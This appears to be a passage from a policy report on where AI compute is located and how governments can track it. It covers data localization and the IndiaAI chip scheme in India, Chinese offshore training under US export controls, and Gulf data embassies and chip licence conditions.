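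Although the order is strict, it mainly affects where companies store data. The central bank later said that companies may process payments abroad if they bring the data back to India within 24 hours, The Tribune reported in June 2019. According to Freshfields' *Reserve Bank of India catches the localised data bug*, they may also keep data on the foreign part of an international payment outside India. A payment company could therefore run a fraud detector on chips in Singapore if it deleted the data there afterwards.

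The securities regulator's 2023 rules for cloud services are more important for AI because they cover processing as well as storage. A stockbroker that uses a chatbot to process client records must do so on machines in India, except for foreign investors' data. Insurers must keep electronic policy records in Indian data centres, and telecom licences restrict sending customers' account details abroad. Government departments buy cloud services from providers approved and audited by the IT ministry, MeitY, and these providers must keep the government's data in India.

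Together these rules give cloud companies a good reason to serve models from India, but little reason to train frontier models there.

### The IndiaAI Mission's shared chips

The Indian government's main contribution to AI compute is the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion). Part of this pays for approved users to rent AI chips from private companies, which own and run them. The government chose the first ten companies from 19 bidders, according to its e-governance agency (NeGD, 2025). Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists 14 successful bidders, including Reliance's Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. They keep the chips in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute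 Capacity*.

The latest exact official count is 38,231 chips, which a minister gave to parliament in March 2026 (IANS, *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38000 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, 2026). A trade report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, puts the total at 62,000 after a reported expansion. Both figures count chips that companies have committed to the scheme, rather than chips in use. By mid-2025, companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved by then (Outlook Business, *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*).

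Estimates of actual use are lower still. In February 2026, Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* found that 15,114 of about 40,000 chips were in use. A month later, Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* put the share at a fifth and attributed this to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. The two probably define use differently, but by both counts most of the chips were idle. In October a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake".

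If all 38,231 chips were as fast as an H100 and worked as one cluster, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 76 days at 40% utilization. But they are spread over at least 14 companies, an average of about 2,700 each. That is fewer than the 3,200 needed for a run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, although the largest providers have far more.

### Announced sites and working capacity

The shared chips would draw roughly 54 megawatts, a small part of India's data centre capacity. In a study supported by Amazon Web Services, Centre for Society and Policy (2026) collected figures that put this capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, with another 1.4 gigawatts under construction and 5 gigawatts planned. *India's Data Centre Capacity Soars 4x to 1,500 MW, Fueling AI Boom* reports the government's figure of 1,500 megawatts, four times the capacity in 2020. Ordinary servers probably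 use most of this capacity.

Several companies have announced very large plans:

| Company | Date of announcement | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | May 2023 | $12.7 billion for cloud infrastructure by 2030 |
| Google | October 2025 | $15 billion over five years, including a gigawatt-scale AI campus at Visakhapatnam |
| Microsoft | December 2025 | $17.5 billion over four years, including a new cloud region in Hyderabad |
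| Adani | February 2026 | $100 billion for AI-ready data centres by 2035 |
| Reliance | February 2026 | $110 billion over seven years, including gigawatt-scale data centres at Jamnagar |

*These are spending plans. The sums cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they are not comparable with each other or with working capacity.*

At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt could power about 700,000 chips, nearly 19 times the number in the government's scheme. A completed one-gigawatt campus could train models that the entire shared pool could not. Foreign companies already offer most of the AI chips available to rent in India, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. India's government will therefore share authority over much of this compute with the US government, though some large Indian sites have no identified American or Chinese operator.

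### Why companies build in India

The companies cite data rules among their reasons for investing, but seldom as the only reason. Microsoft described its investment in terms of scale, skills and sovereignty, and announced sovereign cloud services for Indian customers at the same time. Amazon said it was responding to growing demand for cloud services. Google described Visakhapatnam as a hub with its own undersea cable connections, which would also help it serve people outside India. Such announcements are weak evidence of motive, because a company that needs land and permits has good reason to praise its host's priorities.

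According to the Centre for Society and Policy, states including Uttar Pradesh, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu offer data centre companies some mix of capital subsidies, cheaper power and exemptions from stamp duty and electricity duty. The national budget for 2026–27 proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services worldwide. These companies would have to serve Indian customers through a reseller in India.

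Related companies also get more certainty about tax. When an Indian subsidiary does work for its foreign parent, tax officials may dispute the price. Under a "safe harbour", they accept the price if the subsidiary earns a set profit margin. According to PRS Legislative Research, the same budget set this margin at 15.5% for all IT services and raised the limit for using the safe harbour from 3 billion to 20 billion rupees. For data centre services to a related foreign company, the budget proposed a margin of 15% on cost.

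The tax holiday is the clearest evidence that India wants to process foreign data as well as its own. Indian localization laws do not require a bank in London to use a server in Hyderabad, so data centres built for such customers must compete on price and quality. The reseller condition gives Indian authorities a local company to question about Indian customers, even when the cloud provider is foreign.

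India's growth is good evidence that a country can attract a lot of compute without a strict general data law, but weaker evidence about the effect of sector rules. Kässi and Lehdonvirta count India among the countries without a strict law. If its payment and securities rules have drawn in data centres, their comparison understates the effect of strict general laws elsewhere. To isolate the effect of the sector rules, researchers would need to know how much data-centre capacity banks, brokers and insurers rent.

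### The allocation process as a KYC record

The IndiaAI Mission has had to solve a practical problem that KYC proposals raise, that of identifying the users of chips spread across many operators. Its 2024 tender made the Mission, rather than the providers, responsible for approving users, according to Inc42. A user applies once to the government and then rents from one of the approved companies.

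Applicants go through several steps, which IndiaAI sets out on its compute portal:

1. The applicant logs in through a government identity service, such as DigiLocker.
2. The applicant uploads documents that prove eligibility. A start-up needs official recognition, for example, and a researcher may need a certain citation record.
3. A designated official checks them. For students and junior researchers this is someone at their institution, and for start-ups a centre linked to the IT ministry.
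4. The applicant submits a project proposal with the technical approach, the expected impact and a list of the computing services required.
5. A government committee reviews requests for more than 5,000 chip-hours, and any request for a subsidy. The subsidy can cover up to 40% of the cost.

At 40% utilization, 5,000 H100-hours amount to about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Someone would need nearly 1,400 requests of that size to reach 10²⁵, so the automatic approvals create little risk of a large hidden run. The central register also makes it much harder to split a run among providers, the pessimists' main worry about having many operators, because an applicant with small allocations from five companies would appear in it five times.

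Much of this list is public. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* has columns for the applicant, organization, provider, number and type of chips, subsidy and project duration. A foreign government can read it without a treaty or a court order, and can use the chip and duration columns to calculate the most compute a project could have used.

However, the list shows only what the committee allocated, not the hours users consumed or the size of any model they trained. The government's totals are also hard to reconcile. By August 2026 it had sanctioned 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), but the Centre for Society and Policy reports that it had already committed 4.4 billion rupees in subsidies by November 2025. These figures imply a subsidy of about 470 rupees per chip-hour, three times the full hourly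 price of a high-end chip in the scheme. Perhaps the count of hours leaves out the largest projects, which matter most for tracking, such as those to build Indian foundation models.

In the next round, for 10,000 chips, the government will buy five years of chip time from the providers and allocate it itself, according to Business Standard. This could improve the record, because the government would have a financial reason to check how many hours each user consumed. But officials also expect to encourage the providers to sell spare capacity at commercial rates to anyone in the world, which would make the record less complete because those customers would not need to apply through the portal.

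A broader rule partly fills this gap. Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required data centres and cloud providers to record their customers' verified names, addresses and ownership, how long they rent the service and for what purpose. Providers must keep these records for five years after a customer leaves. The rule applies to foreign and Indian customers, with or without a subsidy. It was written to help investigate cyberattacks, so providers don't have to record the number of chips or the amount of compute, and the agency normally sees the records only when it demands them.

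Adding chip-hours for large customers would make this similar to the KYC scheme that Egan and Heim proposed. The government could consider the idea in the consultation paper on AI regulation that it is preparing. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised on 8 October 2026 to publish the paper within a month. It was still delayed on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

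## China: data export controls and training abroad

China's general data law is much stricter than India's, so if such laws could keep frontier training in a country, they should do so in China. But American export controls encourage Chinese companies to train abroad, where they can rent the best chips more easily than they can buy them at home. Many train large models in other countries while keeping work on Chinese customers' data in China.

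### Three laws as one system

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as power grids, banks and telecom networks, to store in China the personal data and "important data" they collect there. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 extends this duty to any company that handles personal data above a volume set by the regulator. The Data Security Law, also of 2021, ranks data by the harm a leak could do to the country. "Core" data, which bears on national security or the foundations of the economy, has the strictest controls, followed by important data.

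The duty to store data in China does not by itself forbid sending a copy abroad. A company can do so by one of three routes:

- **Security assessment.** The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, reviews the planned transfer and may refuse it.
- **Standard contract.** The company and the foreign recipient sign terms that the regulator has written, and the company files the contract with the authorities.
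- **Certification.** An approved body certifies that the company protects the data properly.

The regulator relaxed the thresholds for these routes in March 2024, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024). The current thresholds, as China Briefing's *The “Negative Lists” Easing Data Export in China’s FTZs* and the legal news site Mondaq summarize them, count people from 1 January each year:

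| Data sent abroad | Route |
|---|---|
| Ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people | None needed |
| Ordinary personal data of 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive personal data of fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal data of more than 1 million people, or sensitive personal data of more than 10,000 | Security assessment |
| Any important data | Security assessment |
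| Any personal data from an operator of critical infrastructure | Security assessment |

*Sensitive data includes health records, financial accounts and biometrics. Some transfers, such as those needed to book a flight or pay staff, are exempt.*

The largest change was that the regulator now counts the people whose data a company exports, rather than the people whose data it holds. Under the 2022 rules, a company that held data on a million people needed an assessment before it could export any personal data. Now a shopping app with 50 million Chinese users can send a foreign supplier the names of 60,000 of them without using any of the three routes. An approved assessment lasts three years. The new thresholds are another reason to think that Kässi and Lehdonvirta's score of 6 for China is too high for ordinary commercial data, though it is about right for a bank or a power company.

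"Important data" used to be the hardest category to plan for, because Chinese rules define it by the damage that a leak or alteration could do to national security, the economy or public health, and a cautious lawyer could apply that definition to almost any data. Since 2024, according to the law firm Pillsbury, a company needs to seek an assessment only if a regulator has told it that its data is important or has published a notice saying so.

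Free trade zones publish "negative lists" of data that still needs a formal export procedure, and other data can leave the zone freely. DLA Piper (2026) calls these lists the clearest guidance so far on what counts as "important data". Beijing's first list, from August 2024, covered five fields, including AI training data. The list now covers nine, and according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing*, companies throughout the city can use it. The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that the list relaxes the thresholds for companies that export sensitive audio, images or text, but not video, to train models. Officials in Beijing evidently expected companies to send training data abroad.

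The law is a minor obstacle to pre-training, since public web text is seldom listed as important data. It is a greater obstacle to fine-tuning on customer records. A hospital group that wanted to fine-tune a model abroad on the records of a million patients would need an assessment and might not pass it.

### Renting chips in other countries

Carnegie's account of Alibaba and ByteDance training in Southeast Asia comes from a Financial Times report, which The Irish Times republished as *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China. A data centre operator in Singapore said the reason was access to the best chips. China had relaxed its data rules a year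 before the move to restrict the H20, which may have made training abroad easier, but the timing fits the chip restrictions much better.

The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025) describes one rental. According to a summary of the investigation in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, the Indonesian telecom company Indosat bought 32 server racks for about $100 million and installed them in Jakarta. Each rack holds 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304. Indosat's customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Lawyers considered the arrangement legal at the time, and INF said it did no military research.

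If each chip has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, the Jakarta cluster could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at 40% utilization. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold, although the cluster is tiny compared with those of the leading American developers. The health and financial records involved in INF's business are among the hardest data to take out of China, so the company presumably used the Jakarta chips for more general training, or for data from elsewhere.

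An earlier Wall Street Journal report, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), describes a Chinese developer that took data abroad for training, renting about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia. In March 2025 its engineers brought 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video there, and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. They had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data because they expected it to be hard to change once it was abroad. China's data export rules would have covered any personal or important data in those files, but the report is about American rules and doesn't discuss China's.

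The most prominent case concerns Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips in Thailand to train Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (*Caijing*, 2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US export control agency began in August to map how Chinese companies legally rent chips overseas.

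It is uncertain how much of China's AI compute is abroad. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that capacity rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. About two-thirds of the rental demand is in Southeast Asia, which would put roughly 15% of all Chinese compute there. Most Chinese compute is still in China, but the rented chips matter more for training than their share suggests, because they are the kind that Chinese companies have the most trouble getting at home.

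### Work that stays in China

Chinese law allows companies to move private data out of the country after an assessment. Industry insiders overstated the restriction when they told the Financial Times that a company customizing a model with a local client's data has to train in China because it may not export private data. The difference may be small in practice, because a bank with more than 10,000 customers would need permission to export their account records, and few clients would wait for it when the model could be customized on a smaller cluster in China.

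Serving mostly stays in China too. *Caijing* reports that many companies now follow a compromise known as "train abroad, infer at home". Data law is only one possible reason for serving models in China. The magazine's sources say that serving a model demands less of the chips than training does, and the Financial Times found companies turning to Chinese-made chips for this work. A Chinese chatbot's users are also in China, so it would probably run on Chinese servers even without the three laws, just as Alibaba and ByteDance use Southeast Asian data centres to serve their customers overseas.

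According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek trained its models in China, having built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans and worked closely with Huawei on Chinese ones. It was subject to the same data laws as Alibaba and ByteDance, so its supply of chips, rather than those laws, can explain why it stayed while they went abroad. This is only one company, but it supports the view that localization matters little for frontier training.

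### The American rule of November 2026

The rentals described so far took place when American law controlled the shipment of chips but seldom their remote use. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed that in mid-November 2026 with an interim rule, announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A bill that would write similar powers into law had passed the House of Representatives but was still pending in the Senate.

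Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to have an American licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and files monthly reports. Tang (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centres with Chinese customers must identify their end users.

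The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so about 760 H100s reach the limit. In 90 days they could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. The Jakarta cluster is more than seven times the limit. Garcia Herrero concludes that the rule covers almost any AI data centre.

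Companies began to adjust before the rule came out. Chinese companies were trying to reserve overseas capacity, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Nvidia had reportedly begun to require its overseas cloud partners to have at least 51% non-Chinese use (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). After the rule came out, some sellers told smaller cloud companies that they would get no chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). An industry source quoted in Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) said that Nvidia would temporarily stop server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

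China's data laws did not change in November 2026, but access to chips abroad did, which gives researchers an unusually good test of why Chinese developers trained abroad. If they now bring their training home, the reason must have been access to chips. Yicai's source expects them to build with Chinese chips in 2027, even if progress is slower and returns are lower.

Chinese companies have some capacity to train large models on Chinese-made chips. In July 2026 the Chinese company Sugon opened a cluster of 100,000 such chips, according to *Caijing*. Garcia Herrero estimates that two leading Chinese chips perform 55% to 75% below an H100. If Sugon's chips are comparable, the cluster is equivalent to 25,000 to 45,000 H100s and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in two to four months. This assumes that 100,000 chips work together as efficiently as a smaller number of faster ones,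 which is hard to achieve.

### What the Chinese government can see

Chinese officials have several sources of information about domestic compute that don't depend on data localization. Since 2022 a national program called "East Data, West Computing" has steered new data centres towards eight regional hubs, which it aims to link in a national computing network. Large projects also need an energy review before construction, so officials learn the planned size and location of a cluster before it has any chips.

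The industry ministry's published total for AI computing capacity in June 2026 was 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), according to *Caijing*, with 55.9% in the eastern provinces and 32.6% in the west. If the ministry measures speed as Nvidia does for the H100, the total equals about 2.2 million H100s. Across all computing facilities, equipment filled 71.4% of the racks. Experts told the magazine that ordinary capacity was plentiful but high-end capacity for very large models was scarce, which explains how companies could be short of compute while racks were empty.

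China's rules on foreign chips also give officials information about AI compute. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), which cites the technology publication The Information. According to the newspaper's summary, companies must state how many chips they want and why. If officials keep those applications, they have a partial register of the best imported chips in the country and their intended uses, though it would not include smuggled chips. China has also objected to tracking features in Nvidia's chips, so it evidently does not want others to have the same information.

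The government can also learn something about training abroad. A company that applies for a security assessment has to describe the data, the foreign recipient and the purpose of the transfer. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must register it with the internet regulator, wherever it trained the model. The security assessments are an incomplete source, since a developer that trains in Malaysia on public web text may have nothing to declare, and the 2024 relaxation further reduced the number of transfers that officials review. But Alibaba and ByteDance are Chinese companies with most of their staff in China, so officials can ask them directly what they are training in Johor.

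### What outsiders can see

Foreign researchers have to work with estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access to get about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Subtracting the 23% that the Institute for Progress places abroad leaves about 2.2 million in China, almost exactly the ministry's total. The match is encouraging but could be luck, because the range is wide and the figures come from different dates and methods.

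A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated China's compute from demand, but the result depended heavily on the share of chips assumed to be in use at a given moment. The central guess was 20%, within a range of 10% to 30%. Changing that share by one percentage point moved the estimate by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than the whole of Alibaba's Zhangbei site. Epoch AI deliberately excludes smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad from its figures for Chinese chip owners.

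These national totals would not show whether a particular company had started a training run, and outsiders have no routine way to find out. Satellite images may show a large new building, but not its customers. Chinese law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign authorities without approval.

Rented compute is only somewhat easier to see from outside. Garcia Herrero found no public data on how much capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia serves Chinese companies. She estimates the share at 32% based on known owners and tenants, or 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. In 2025 Singapore's government said that servers which might contain Nvidia chips had gone on to Malaysia, but that it did not know their final destination (Fortune, 2025). This is evidence against the optimists' view that a state will know what is on its own territory.

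Outside China, American investigators can seek help from companies and the host government. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, in 2024. According to the Associated Press, the department requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and its agents then inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore's police. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China, and the case was still open in November 2026. The inquiry was slow, but it combined US authority over American chips with Singapore's authority over its own territory. Inside China, American investigators would need the Chinese government's cooperation at nearly every step.

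### Concentration at home, scattering abroad

China's data laws tend to concentrate compute in China by giving companies a reason to keep fine-tuning and serving models there, where only the Chinese government can inspect the machines. American chip controls, rather than data localization, have scattered large training runs by sending Chinese developers to operators in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Japan.

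A ban on exporting all training data, including the data needed for pre-training, could have limited the spread of training abroad. Companies would have had to choose between using weaker chips at home and collecting data abroad. China has instead loosened its data export rules since 2024, and its special thresholds for AI training suggest that officials wanted companies to keep the option of training abroad.

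Chinese training abroad is both a security problem and a source of information for the US government. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in May 2026 that leaving cloud access unregulated might be deliberate, partly because it let Washington see what Chinese technology companies were doing. US officials should learn more under the new rule where they grant licences, since operators must identify their users. Where officials refuse licences, or operators turn Chinese customers away to avoid the trouble, some of the training will probably move to Chinese chips in data centres in China. The US would then have slowed its rivals down but would know less about what they were training.

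## The Gulf: data embassies and chip licences with conditions

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are planning much more AI compute than their own populations could use. They rely on American chips, so the US government has been able to attach conditions to the supply. It may learn more about compute in the Gulf through those conditions than it can about compute in countries that import chips freely. Data law has had less influence on where the chips go, although Saudi Arabia has proposed an unusual law that would allow a data centre in Riyadh to operate under another country's rules.

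### Data rules in Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law became fully enforceable in September 2024. The 2021 text generally required a regulator's approval before personal data could leave the country, but amendments in 2023 removed that requirement. A company may now send data abroad for listed purposes, such as carrying out a contract with the person concerned, if the transfer doesn't threaten national security and includes no more data than necessary. The destination must protect the data adequately, or the company must use a safeguard such as standard contract clauses. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's score of 5 for Saudi Arabia therefore fits the 2021 text better than the amended law, which is closer to the GDPR.

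The rules for government data have been stricter. In 2018 the National Cybersecurity Authority required government bodies and private operators of critical infrastructure to keep their information on servers inside the country. A 2024 revision dropped that blanket requirement and left storage location to rules for classified data and particular sectors.

Data location rules may have attracted some compute to the Gulf. Amazon's Saudi cloud region, a $5.3 billion project due to open in December 2026, takes the country's data location requirements into account, according to the trade site ServerNews. It will also give Saudi customers faster responses, so Amazon might have built it even without the rules.

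The UAE's federal data law of 2021 allows transfers to approved countries, and to others with a suitable contract or the person's consent. It doesn't cover government data, or health and banking data that have their own laws. A much stricter 2019 law bars companies from storing or processing health records abroad unless a ministerial exemption applies.

Two financial free zones, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Abu Dhabi Global Market, have their own courts, data regulators and GDPR-style privacy laws. Federal civil and commercial law doesn't apply in them, but federal criminal law does. An investigator who wants a cloud company's customer records may therefore face different privacy rules depending on where the company is registered, even if the servers are in the same building.

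Domestic data can't explain the size of the largest Gulf projects. Under the earlier assumptions, serving ten million people, roughly the population of the UAE, would take about 12,000 H100s even if they used AI agents heavily. A one-gigawatt campus holds roughly 500,000 newer chips, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), and would have about a hundred times as much computing power. *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the head of G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the UAE's main project, has presented AI services as a possible export.

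### The draft Global AI Hub Law

A data embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host country lets another country's law govern the data. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia wanted copies of its most important records to survive an attack or disaster at home. Under the agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian server rooms without Estonia's permission.

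Saudi Arabia wants to offer something similar to many countries and companies. In April 2025 its communications regulator, CST (2025), invited comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law with three types of hub:

| Type of hub | Who would use it | Whose law would govern the data |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own data and services | That government's law, under an agreement between the two states |
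| Extended | A large AI or cloud company, for customers around the world | The law of a foreign country that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia |
| Virtual | A large AI or cloud company, for customers around the world | The law of a foreign country on a Saudi list, with Saudi courts helping to enforce that country's orders |

The consultation closed in May 2025, but the draft had not become law a year later, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

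The exemption from Saudi law could cover hardware as well as data. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes a data embassy as a private data centre that hosts a foreign entity's data, applications, infrastructure and services under foreign law. If "infrastructure" includes the servers, a Saudi inspector might need the foreign country's permission even to count the chips.

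Saudi Arabia would keep some power to intervene under a clause in the draft on protecting the Kingdom's "safety, national security, and sovereignty" (quoted in Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, 2025). A government could use that wording to justify almost any inspection, so the agreement for each hub would need to specify what it allows. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) warns companies about possible conflicts between their home country's law and Saudi national interests.

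According to Reed Smith, a hub's privileges would last for an agreed period or up to 120 days, depending on its type. Four months of legal protection would be too short to justify building a data centre, so the 120 days presumably start when an agreement ends, to give customers time to move their data.

### Who could demand records or visit a hub

Suppose an American cloud company ran an extended hub near Riyadh under German law, and a German carmaker trained a large model there. German authorities could demand the customer records much as they would in Germany. The US government could send the cloud company a valid order under the CLOUD Act, though German and EU law might forbid the company to comply. Saudi officials would control the building permit and the electricity supply, but they might have to invoke the security clause to enter the server rooms or find out who was using the servers.

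If a Saudi company ran a private hub for the Indian government, the US government would have no authority over the operator. US officials would probably need India's consent to see the records, and consent from both India and Saudi Arabia to visit. The remaining legal basis for US oversight would be the origin of the chips. The US could make inspections a condition of the export licence, but it would have to do so before the chips were exported.

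Data embassies are therefore a problem for the optimists, because the host government would have promised not to enforce some of its rules on its own territory. They could also make localization less effective at attracting compute. If India accepted a hub in Riyadh as a substitute for storage in India, an Indian bank could keep its data under Indian law without anyone building a server in India.

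### Chips approved, delivered and working

The figures that companies and governments give for Gulf compute describe different stages, from spending plans to working chips.

| Company | Approved by the US | Delivered | Working | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (UAE) | 21,500 A100-equivalents, then 60,400 more | 21,500 A100-equivalents by late 2025 | Used to serve models from OpenAI and others | $10 billion or more of spending across the Gulf by 2030 |
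| G42 (UAE) | 35,000 GB300-equivalents in November 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | — | First 200 MW expected in 2026 | 1 GW, then 5 GW |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 35,000 GB300-equivalents in November 2025 | Some AMD systems | AMD systems, by August 2026 | 84 MW more with Nvidia |

*A dash means that the sources named in this section give no figure. The GB300 is a recent Nvidia chip, about two and a half times as fast as an H100.*

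Microsoft gives the clearest account of chips that have arrived. By late 2025, it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s to the UAE, as a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. Together they are roughly as powerful as 6,700 H100s and could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks at 40% utilization. Microsoft received licences for the larger batch in September 2025. Warner's *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (2026) reports the company's spending plan for the region.

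G42's campus in Abu Dhabi would be far larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a one-gigawatt data centre as the start of a five-gigawatt campus. G42 is building this first phase, called Stargate UAE, with American partners including OpenAI and Oracle. In late October 2026, EconoTimes reported that the first 200 megawatts were still expected that year. At Soliman's ratio, 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips, nearly three times as many as the US approved for G42 in 2025. That many GB300s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

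Humain, the Saudi government's AI company, had systems with AMD's MI355X chips serving customers in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, it announced a plan for up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, or about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The first were due in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027. The total is below the licensed 35,000, but the newer chips are faster and may each count as more than one GB300, so Humain could still need another licence.

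Humain's longer-term plans also depend on money and electricity. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports two loans from the National Infrastructure Fund. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), one pays for chips that would draw about 25 megawatts, and the other pays for grid connections that could eventually supply a gigawatt. Humain is therefore preparing power for about 40 times as much computing equipment as the chip loan will buy.

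### Iranian attacks and the Abu Dhabi campus

The Iran war that began in February 2026 made a single huge campus look risky. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

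The same report cites four unnamed sources who expected the UAE to replace the planned 26-square-kilometre campus with a network of data centres around the country. The first gigawatt would probably stay where it was, with added protection. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, but it continually reviewed the project's security and resilience.

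Spreading the campus out would make inspections slower, especially if officials kept the sites secret. The redesign also includes electronic jamming equipment, which could interfere with location checks that rely on satellite signals. But if the new sites all had the same operator, a customer would still find it hard to hide a training run by dividing it among them.

The attacks are also an argument against strict localization. A government that requires every copy of its data to stay in the country could lose them all in one war. Estonia put copies in Luxembourg because of this danger. Saudi Arabia was proposing to host other countries' data embassies before the war, but Gulf governments now have a good reason to want their own abroad.

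### The conditions on the 2025 licences

On 19 November 2025, the US government allowed G42 and Humain to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and promised continuing checks on compliance. It did not explain what the companies had to report or whether they had to screen their customers.

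Microsoft revealed only a little more about its own licences, saying that their terms covered cybersecurity, national security and other matters of technology. Its president, Brad Smith, also mentioned physical security in an interview for Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*. The political terms of the UAE's agreement with the United States are better known. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times.

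The unpublished terms might resemble those of an earlier American scheme. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security let foreign data centres apply to receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their customers and security measures and accept visits from American officials. Similar terms for G42 and Humain would give a government much of what it needs to track compute.

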